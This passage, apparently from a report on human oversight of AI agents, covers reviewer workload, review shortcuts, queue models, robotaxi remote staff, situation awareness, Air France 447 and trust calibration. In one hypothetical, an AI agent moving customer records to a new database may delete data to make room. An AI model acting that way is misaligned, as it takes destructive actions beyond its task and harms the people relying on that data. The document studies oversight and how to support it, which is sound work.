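Researchers can also add a simple second task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. A third approach uses physiological signs of workload, such as wider pupils, a more regular heartbeat or changes in brain activity.

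These measures can disagree. An overseer who works harder to keep up with a growing pile of reviews may catch as many errors as before while their NASA-TLX score rises. One who stops reading carefully may report a lower workload and catch fewer errors. Someone absorbed in reading may still respond quickly to a tone, because listening interferes with reading less than a second reading task would. A faster heart rate could come from a hard review, worry about a deadline or coffee. A low workload score is reassuring only if the overseer is also catching errors.

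Physiological measures are also hard to use at work. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, report that workload can be estimated with better than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but only with eye trackers and body-worn sensors. For sailors who monitor a submarine's cybersecurity alerts, they propose estimating workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth, how often it manoeuvres and how many other vessels it is tracking. This is a hypothesis, and they have not yet tested whether the estimates predict how well people review alerts.

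### Why checking is hard work

Dhanorkar and colleagues divide developers' oversight into four kinds of work: control set in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. The first two take effort before the agent has produced anything. One developer constantly updated a file of instructions for the agent, while another used the default settings. When planning, developers had to decide how much to spell out. One told the agent to write in Python even though that seemed obvious, and others broke the work into small pieces that they could test separately.

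Stepping in during live monitoring could be frustrating. When one developer's correction failed to get an agent back on track, they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Developers discussed later review more than any other work. People who write code know what they were trying to do and which alternatives they rejected, but a reviewer has to work this out from the result. One developer who wanted a very small change, such as a different font size, spent quite a while working out how the agent's code was organised. Another compared the task to reading someone else's handwriting. A correction can also mean starting the review again, because the agent may have changed other parts of the code while fixing the fault. A developer who asks for two corrections to a 200-line change and rereads everything each time has read 600 lines.

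To cope, developers used four shortcuts when reviewing:

- **Judging the plan.** Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it. This saves a lot of reading but misses any departure from the plan.
- **Relying on tests.** Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment are a reminder that code can pass its checks and still be wrong.
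- **Skimming.** Developers glanced over the names of functions or the agent's summary of its changes. One asked the agent for a diagram of the code, which helps with large changes but could contain the agent's own misunderstandings.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

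One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents is a reasonable check if they tend to make different mistakes, but much less useful if they tend to make the same ones.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much code agents produce. But developers who trust the agent in areas they don't know well are checking least where they are least able to spot a mistake. The interviews cannot show how common the shortcuts are or how many errors they let through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company.

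### Does a better display help?

A display that makes the agent's work easier to follow should reduce the effort of checking it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using a research system whose agent browses the web.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Participants found the agent's log long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to the work if they didn't check it straight away.

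The second study compared three summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They spent nearly nine minutes per answer with the checklist and about six and a half with the others. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

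For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one. The published averages fit only one breakdown, in which participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small improvement came entirely from correct answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

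When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. With so few participants, both differences are uncertain, and the difference in time could be chance. A plausible reason for the higher confidence is that the new display showed a green tick beside a requirement even when the agent's log wrongly recorded it as met. An overseer could therefore finish sooner and feel more confident without checking anything more.

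### A survey of mental fatigue

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). Of those who used AI, 14% said they had at some point been mentally exhausted from using or overseeing AI tools more than they could cope with, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Among software engineers and developers, the figure was 18%, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

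Workers whose use of AI required more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting text written by a language model as an example of work that needs a lot of oversight. Among workers who had experienced "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

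The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* describes a study in which workers with brain fry, a form of mental overload, reported 39% more major errors. Perceived productivity peaked at three AI tools and was lower among people who used more than four. Using AI to take over repetitive tasks was associated with 15% lower scores for burnout, which the researchers define as emotional exhaustion and distinguish from brain fry.

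The survey supports the claim that checking AI output tires people, but it is weak evidence about how much AI they can handle. Respondents had to judge both whether they were exhausted and whether AI was the cause. They were asked if this had ever happened, so a single occasion was enough for a yes. At most about 210 people said yes, which makes the figures for individual professions imprecise. People with demanding jobs may use more tools and be more tired for reasons unrelated to AI. Respondents also reported their own errors, and those who felt foggy may have noticed more of their mistakes or fewer.

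The Decoder notes that BCG also advises companies on adopting AI, although that does not obviously favour a high or a low figure. The peak at three tools is the number most likely to mislead an organisation, because it counts tools rather than agents. One person may use four chatbots to write a single report, while another uses one program to run ten agents.

### How many agents one person can supervise

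Researchers who study people controlling several robots use a measure called fan-out. If an agent can work unattended for a time NT (the neglect time) and then needs attention for a time IT (the interaction time), the number of agents one person can keep busy is

fan-out = 1 + NT ÷ IT

An agent that works for 20 minutes and then needs a 4-minute review gives a fan-out of 6, because the overseer can fit six 4-minute reviews into each 24-minute cycle. Longer unattended runs raise the fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than run time. If the agent works for 40 minutes and produces twice as much to check, and the review takes 8 minutes, the fan-out is still 6. If the overseer sends the work back for a 5-minute correction and then spends 4 minutes rereading it, the fan-out for that round is only 2.25.

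The formula also assumes that the agents finish neatly in turn. In practice, two may finish together and then none for ten minutes. The simplest queue model has requests arriving at random and one person handling them in turn, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If the person is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average review time

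If reviews average 4 minutes, the wait is 16 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 76 minutes when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, both waits would be half as long.

This model suits a reviewer who takes requests from a large organisation. Someone supervising their own agents faces shorter queues, because an agent that is waiting for a review does not send another request. Keeping the averages of 20 minutes unattended and 4 minutes of review, but letting both vary at random, gives these results:

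| Agents | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait for a review | Reviews per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 9.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 12.1 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 13.9 |
| 10 | 98% | 16.8 minutes | 14.7 |

Going from six agents to ten increases the work reviewed by only about 21% and leaves the overseer almost no time to think about anything else. Six is better treated as a maximum than a target, and four may be more sensible if the overseer has other work.

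These figures leave out the time it takes to switch between agents. An overseer who returns to an agent has to remember what it was doing and why, and nearly all of this effort comes at the start of the review. In the large-organisation model, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time gets a request every 5 minutes on average. If switching adds 30 seconds to each review, they are busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises from 16 minutes to about 40. If it adds a full minute, they are busy all the time and the queue keeps growing.

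By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who cuts each review from 4 minutes to 3 reduces the average wait from 16 minutes to 4.5. This gives reviewers a reason to rush, but neither formula includes the errors they miss as a result.

### Too little to do

Organisations can relieve an overloaded reviewer by filtering what they see. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which corporate security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false alarms. Removing every false alarm would leave about 760 alerts a day, roughly half as many as the teams handled. But a filter that also dealt with nearly all the routine alerts would leave reviewers waiting for rare events.

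Underload is a workload so low that it no longer holds a person's attention. It differs from rest because the overseer still has to be ready to act. Underloaded people are often bored, but a long stream of dull reviews can also bore people, even when it leaves them no free time. One likely result of underload is that overseers detect less as a long watch goes on.

Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, points out that one person can face overload and underload on the same day, and that the two call for almost opposite responses. Giving a bored overseer more agents may keep them engaged, but will overload them if all the agents need help at once. Having software approve routine requests reduces the work, but the overseer then sees fewer requests and loses the ordinary ones that showed them what normal looks like. Breaks and clearer displays do less to worsen either problem.

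The market research firm IDC sees both risks in corporate finance departments. According to Cyprus Mail, IDC found that 70% to 74% of finance and accounting respondents, depending on the task, either reviewed only exceptions or kept people involved in most decisions. Someone who reviews only exceptions may have little to do for hours, while someone involved in most decisions may have hundreds to get through.

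Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the amount of review to the sailor's capacity. Software would handle more of the low-risk alerts when the crew is busy and pass more of them to the sailor when things are quiet. The system would also require the sailor to review some alerts, to stay in practice. But a submarine crew is often busiest when an attack would do the most damage, so the software would filter the most alerts at a dangerous time. As a safeguard, the system would let more alerts through whenever outside connections make an attack more likely.

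### The remote staff of robotaxi fleets

Driverless taxi companies have already had to decide how many vehicles each staff member can support. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 human remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents do not continuously watch the cars. A car requests advice when it needs it, for example about a path around an obstacle, and its software decides whether to follow the advice.

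Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, and six other companies described such work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo wrote in its letter that the average time between a request and the advice was "a matter of seconds" and that the car usually resolves its question before anyone answers. If each request took 30 seconds of a person's time and each car ran for about 21 minutes between requests, the fan-out formula would allow 43 cars per person.

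Such a ratio is easier to manage when staff share the work. At Waymo, a car's request can go to anyone who is free and trained for it. In the queue model, a request to one person who is busy 80% of the time waits on average four times as long as a typical review takes. If 70 people share the queue and are each busy 80% of the time, about one request in 20 has to wait.

The pool works well as long as the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treated a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and they were designed to wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.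 Waymo reported in a regulatory filing that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

The problems affected emergency services as well as passengers. At a hearing on the power cut, officials discussed an ambulance that a Waymo vehicle had delayed for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold before they reached the company, though this does not show how long a car waited for advice.

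A rough calculation shows how the same staff can be underloaded one hour and overwhelmed the next. Suppose each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. This creates 25 hours of work every hour, which keeps 70 people busy 36% of the time. Now suppose that during a blackout, 400 of the cars each request help once every two minutes. Those cars alone create 100 hours of work every hour, and 70 people can do at most 70. Hiring enough staff for the blackout would leave them with even less to do on an ordinary day.

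Nobody outside the companies has the figures needed for this calculation. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, and that Waymo also withheld its ratio of staff to vehicles. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Without knowing how often requests arrive, outsiders cannot tell whether a 12-hour shift is exhausting or mostly empty.

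Fast answers can also be wrong. According to the senator's report, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The senator's office suggests that a delayed connection or unfamiliarity with US road rules may have caused the error, but the finding does not establish either cause or show that the worker was overloaded.

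Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of cars available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Taking cars out of service limits the workload without the need for a large reserve of idle staff. It would help less in a sudden blackout, because the cars already on the road would still need remote assistance.

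## Situation awareness and skill: being able to step in

A remote worker who answers a robotaxi's request has seconds to make sense of a street they were not watching a moment earlier. To answer correctly, they need enough time, an understanding of what is going on around the car (which psychologists call situation awareness), and the skill to act on it.

### Three levels of awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. An overseer who sees that the agent has tried the same copy four times has reached the first level. If they realise the new database is full, they have reached the second. If they foresee that the agent may delete something to make room, they have reached the third,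 and can step in before it does.

Attention is necessary for all this but is not enough. Someone can carefully read every line of the agent's log and still not realize that the database is full, because they don't know what the error message means. A break would not solve this problem, though it would help an overseer who had stopped reading the log.

Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation without warning and asking people what is happening and what will happen next. Asking people to rate their own understanding is less useful, because those who misunderstand a situation seldom know it.

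### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in taking over from a system that has been doing the work. Before the agent starts, the overseer of the database move knows where every record is. That knowledge goes out of date as the agent works, and nothing forces the overseer to update it, because the agent can proceed without them. Then the agent stops with an error, and the overseer has to find out which records are in which database, whether customers have placed orders in the meantime, and whether starting again would create duplicates. They must do this before they can safely change anything, possibly while customers are locked out. If they had moved the records by hand, they would already know most of it.

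Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this sequence in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Each time it made a significant change to the aircraft's altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they judged whether the change went in the same direction, up or down, as the previous one. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer waits, the volunteers responded more slowly and looked around the display less.

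The rule required the volunteers to remember the last change, so ordinary forgetting may explain some of the delay, although forgetting where things stood is arguably part of being out of the loop. The larger limitation is that the volunteers never had to take over and only pressed a key to accept or reject what the autopilot had done.

### The lumberjack effect

More automation tends to improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. In the meta-analysis, a system counted as more automated if it covered later stages of this process or did more of the work at any one stage.

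For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the degree of automation and each outcome. It is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and around 0 if there is no consistent direction. The averages were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
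| Performance when the person had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two results are the firmest. The evidence on awareness is mixed, as five experiments found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The meta-analysis also counted some errors, such as following a system's wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, so using this result to explain why people make errors is partly circular. Because the method ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, the averages show the direction of an effect but not its size in seconds or mistakes.

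The researchers drew a practical conclusion from six experiments that compared systems that analyse information for the person with systems that choose the action. In this comparison, the correlation with takeover performance was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments appear to have measured takeover performance, and both came from the group that ran the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as different in kind from simple systems.

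Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, trained 204 students to direct simulated air traffic by hand. The students then used automation that dealt with 24 of 30 conflicts between aircraft over three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the system resolved each of these conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. For the other half, it marked pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the students decided which pairs would come too close. Both systems missed the same six conflicts.

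Students whose system chose the action took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a conflict it had missed than students who made their own decisions. At 510 knots, an example speed from the simulation, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, and the students had to keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the conflicts missed by the system they resolved, and the students who made their own decisions raised more false alarms. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the delay may have had another cause. The students with more automation also trusted it more, so they may have looked later.

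The study's main purpose was to predict when a person would recover badly. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload rating rose one point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A one-point rise in fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.4, and a one-point rise in trust increased them by a factor of 1.36.

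These results don't yet give an employer a usable warning sign. An earlier study by the same team, with the same kind of automation, found that rising trust slowed people down and workload made no difference. The new study reproduced neither result. The link between high workload and poor recovery is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people recover poorly because automation leaves them with too little to do.

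### Air France 447

An overseer can lose situation awareness within minutes and, with the right information, regain it about as quickly. Skill fades over months or years without practice, and restoring it takes training. When someone intervenes badly, it is often hard to tell whether they lacked awareness or skill, but one aircraft accident has an unusually detailed record.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority, BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. About eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot who took the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed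 from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

Nobody recognised the stall because the crew had lost track of what the aircraft was doing. The copilots were paying attention. They noticed within about 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings, and one read out messages from the display. But no message indicated that the measured airspeeds disagreed, and they never turned to the procedure for unreliable airspeed. BEA thinks the copilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, partly because his training had also associated the shaking of a stall with excessive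 speed.

The captain's return shows how hard it is to regain situation awareness in an emergency. He had nearly 11,000 hours of flying experience. When he came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute but was still close to its cruising altitude. The stall warning stopped within seconds of his return, because the system discarded its readings of the wing's angle when the measured speed was very low. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Anyone who judged by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. BEA notes that the captain needed to ask the copilots what had happened but had no time.

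Lack of skill better explains the first seconds. BEA describes the copilot's control movements as abrupt and excessive. He was flying by hand at an altitude where the speed limit was only about ten knots above the cruising speed. Neither copilot had any in-flight training in manual flying at high altitude, so they had largely never acquired this skill. The evidence that skills faded through disuse is weaker. Long-haul pilots get little practice at take-offs and landings, and the copilot flying had made only 16 landings in the previous six months, despite logging 368 hours. An internal Air France review had also found that some long-haul pilots had poor piloting abilities.

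BEA compared the accident with earlier cases in which crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews did not apply the emergency manoeuvre either, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, yet their flights landed safely. This suggests that flight 447 at first differed from those flights because of its climb, a failure of handling, rather than because its crew failed to diagnose the problem. But once the aircraft had stalled, only someone who understood the situation could have saved it.

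### Colonoscopy without the AI

A study of Polish doctors offers more direct evidence that people may lose ability after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of each examination determined at random whether the system was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

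Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for age and sex, and detection fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, but these are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a fall in their detection.

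The study compares two periods, and other things changed between them, so the random assignment of dates does not make it a randomised test of skill loss. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed.

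Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking. If busier doctors withdrew it faster, they would have found fewer adenomas even with no loss of skill.

The results with AI give another reason for caution. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI, compared with 28.4% when they had worked alone earlier, although the difference could be chance. If AI assistance improves detection, as most trials suggest, something was holding the rate down in the later period even with AI. That could be workload, a different mix of patients, or doctors who had begun to rely on the system.

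According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months. This is a good objection to the word "deskilling", but a weaker one to the idea that AI caused the fall. The doctors may still have known what an adenoma looks like but searched less thoroughly, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI made the doctors less focused and motivated. Such a habit should fade after some weeks without the AI, whereas doctors who had lost the skill would need retraining. Researchers could tell the two apart by switching the system off and following the same doctors. Budzyń and colleagues call for trials in which doctors work both with and without AI in a random order.

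### An overseer who never learned the work

The Polish doctors had decades of practice. Juniors who start work after AI has taken over the tasks their seniors learned from are a harder case. Bainbridge's warning that automation removes everyday practice was mainly about operators who had once had it. Someone out of practice still remembers what good work looks like and can usually relearn a skill faster than a beginner can learn it. A junior without that experience may not notice that anything is wrong.

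An organisation may be slow to notice the effect. Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who learned by doing the work, and each year two of them leave and the company replaces them with people who have only ever reviewed AI output. After five years, half the team has never done the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the gap between advanced programmers and beginners was 40 percentage points. If the newcomers' hit rate were lower by that much and never improved, the team's average would fall by four points a year, which is easy to miss without regular tests.

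The newcomers would probably improve somewhat, but reviewing is a poor way to learn unless someone tells the reviewer what they missed. A programmer finds out at once when their own code crashes, while a reviewer who approves a subtle error may never hear about it. AI could also help juniors learn. Budzyń and colleagues note that doctors are keen to use it in training, but their study included no beginners.

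Not every lost skill matters. Few accountants could do long division quickly by hand, but this does no harm, because calculators almost never make mistakes and a second one can check the first. The skills an overseer needs also depend on what they must do when the system fails. A pilot has to fly the aircraft, while someone who only has to refuse a bad command needs the judgement to recognise it and can leave the repair to others. People usually acquire this judgement by doing the work, so an organisation that needs only judgement may still have to teach juniors the skill.

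### Practice, rotation and a share of the decisions

The most obvious remedy is for overseers to practise without the system. BEA recommended that European regulators require regular exercises in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude. Practice also has to resemble the failure. The crew of flight 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed a few months earlier. According to BEA, they may not have connected it with their situation because the exercise had none of the error messages that filled their display. An overseer who practises only routine work could likewise fail to recognise a real failure. Juniors need enough practice to build the skill to begin with, and a few hours a year is unlikely to be enough.

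Rotation, in which people alternate between working with and without the system, lets them practise unaided during ordinary work. The Polish centres were in effect rotating, since 47% of the later examinations took place without AI. If AI caused the fall in detection, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent the fall. The fall might have been larger without rotation, but the study had no group that used AI every day for comparison. If workload caused the fall instead, the study provides little evidence about rotation.

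A third approach is to let the system gather and analyse information but leave the choice to the person. The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues supports this, at least where seconds count. The price is slower or less accurate routine work. Suppose the system fails in a share p of cases, that letting it choose the action saves an amount b in each of the others, and that each failure then costs an extra amount L because the overseer recovers less well. Letting the system choose pays off if

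(1 − p) × b > p × L

With one failure in five, as in the air traffic simulation, L has to be less than 4 times b. With one failure in 1,000, it has to be less than 999 times b. If the system saves ten seconds of work per case, the second limit is about 2.8 hours of work per failure. The loss from a badly formatted invoice is far smaller than this, and the loss from an aircraft collision is far larger. L may also grow as failures become rarer, because the overseer gets less practice dealing with them.

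It is difficult to keep people involved in an AI agent's decisions, since they use agents to avoid making every choice themselves. An alternative is to help the overseer quickly regain an understanding of the situation. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes two such aids for people who supervise several drones and have been interrupted: a short replay of recent events, and a timeline with the important moments bookmarked. The overseer of the database move could use something similar, such as a list of which records the agent had moved and when, but would still have to know enough about databases to decide what to do next.

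## Trust calibration: relying on the system as much as it deserves

An overseer who knows enough to step in still has to decide which parts of the system's work to check closely. They rarely have time to check everything with equal care, so they choose based on how much they trust the system. The person overseeing the database move might let the agent copy records without reading each command, but read any command that deletes something.

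Researchers distinguish trust from trustworthiness and reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research about organisations and personal relationships as well as machines, gives a common definition of trust. It describes trust as an attitude in which a person expects someone or something to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Trustworthiness is how well the system does its job. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an output or letting an agent run unattended.

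Trust influences how much people rely on a system but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system without fully trusting it, as when an overseer with 200 requests to clear approves some that they have doubts about. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. An employer who wants to know whether overseers accept too much therefore has to look at what they do rather than depend on a questionnaire.

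Lee and See use two older terms for the mistakes that can follow from poorly calibrated trust. Misuse is relying on automation where it is not good enough. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. An overseer who misuses an AI system lets errors through, and one who disuses it spends hours redoing correct work.

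### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Suppose an AI tool reads a company's invoices, enters the amounts into the accounts and gets 990 of every 1,000 right. An overseer who knows this accuracy rate and trusts the tool to exactly that degree has perfectly calibrated trust, but will catch none of the 10 errors if they approve every entry.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The invoice overseer's trust is calibrated to the tool's average performance, but knowing that average does not help them find the ten bad invoices.

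Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose 900 of the invoices are domestic and the tool gets one of them wrong, while the other 100 are in foreign currencies and it gets nine wrong. The tool is right 99.9% of the time on domestic invoices and 91% of the time on foreign ones. An overseer who believes it is right 99% of the time on both has no resolution, even though 99% is the correct average.

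Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. An overseer with functional specificity judges the tool's handling of domestic and foreign invoices separately. One with temporal specificity also revises those judgments when conditions change, for instance in the week after the supplier updates the software. Specificity does not guarantee resolution, since someone may judge the tool separately on every currency and still think it almost equally good at all of them.

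Which cases the overseer checks can make a large difference to their results. Suppose they have time to check 100 invoices and notice 80% of the errors in the ones they check. If they pick invoices at random, they will catch 0.8 errors on average. If they check the foreign ones, they will catch about 7. The amount of checking and their average trust in the tool are the same in both cases.

The weak points of a general-purpose agent are harder to identify than a foreign currency on an invoice, and users do not always try. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a standing rule to let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover everything written in a language such as Python, which the company regards as nearly the same as allowing any command. Such a rule has almost no functional specificity,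 because a Python script can tidy one file or delete a whole folder. However, the rule shows reliance rather than trust, and some users may have written it only to get rid of the prompts.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person agrees with the AI, but this is a poor guide to whether they should have agreed. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two better measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. The person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. Of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person ended up right. Of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

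Here is an invented overseer who has answered 100 yes-or-no questions:

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. This person usually takes good advice but gives up a right answer more often than they keep it.

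They would have scored 75 alone and they score 88 with the AI, which looks like a success. But the AI alone would have scored 90. To do better than the AI, the person has to gain more from standing firm when it is wrong than they lose by refusing it when it is right:

5 × relative self-reliance > 20 × (1 − relative AI reliance)

With a relative AI reliance of 0.8, they would need to raise their relative self-reliance from 0.4 to above 0.8 for the person and the AI to do better together than either does alone. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations, Schemmer's group uses this kind of test to define appropriate reliance, and any pair of the two ratios that passes it qualifies.

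The signal detection model also applies to these numbers. If standing firm counts as flagging the AI's answer, the person's hit rate in these disagreements is 40% and their false-alarm rate is 20%. The resulting d′ is about 0.6, which means they have only a slight ability to tell bad advice from good.

Both ratios depend on the person's first answer. The person ended up with the AI's wrong answer in eight cases. In three of them they had first answered correctly and switched after seeing the AI's answer, and in five they had already made the same mistake alone. Without the first answers, these cases look identical, but they need different remedies. The person needs to be more willing to disagree with the AI in the three cases and to know more about the subject in the five. The 70 cases where both were right are also uninformative. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves out all cases where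 the person and the system initially agree, because they do not clearly show whether the person relied on the system.

This requirement makes the ratios hard to use at work. A developer who had to write the code before reading the agent's version would have no use for the agent, so an organisation can collect first answers only in tests or on a small sample. Asking for them also changes what people do. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a study of explainable AI, cites research in which people who had to commit to an answer first relied less on wrong advice. Overseers may therefore do better in such a test than in their ordinary work.

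Relative self-reliance also overstates how well an overseer catches the AI's errors, because it ignores errors that the person would have made too. The AI in the example was wrong ten times, and the person ended up right in only two of those cases. Their hit rate over all of the AI's errors is therefore 20%, half their relative self-reliance, and the hit rate is the figure that matters for oversight. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that there is still little research on whether they are valid across fields.

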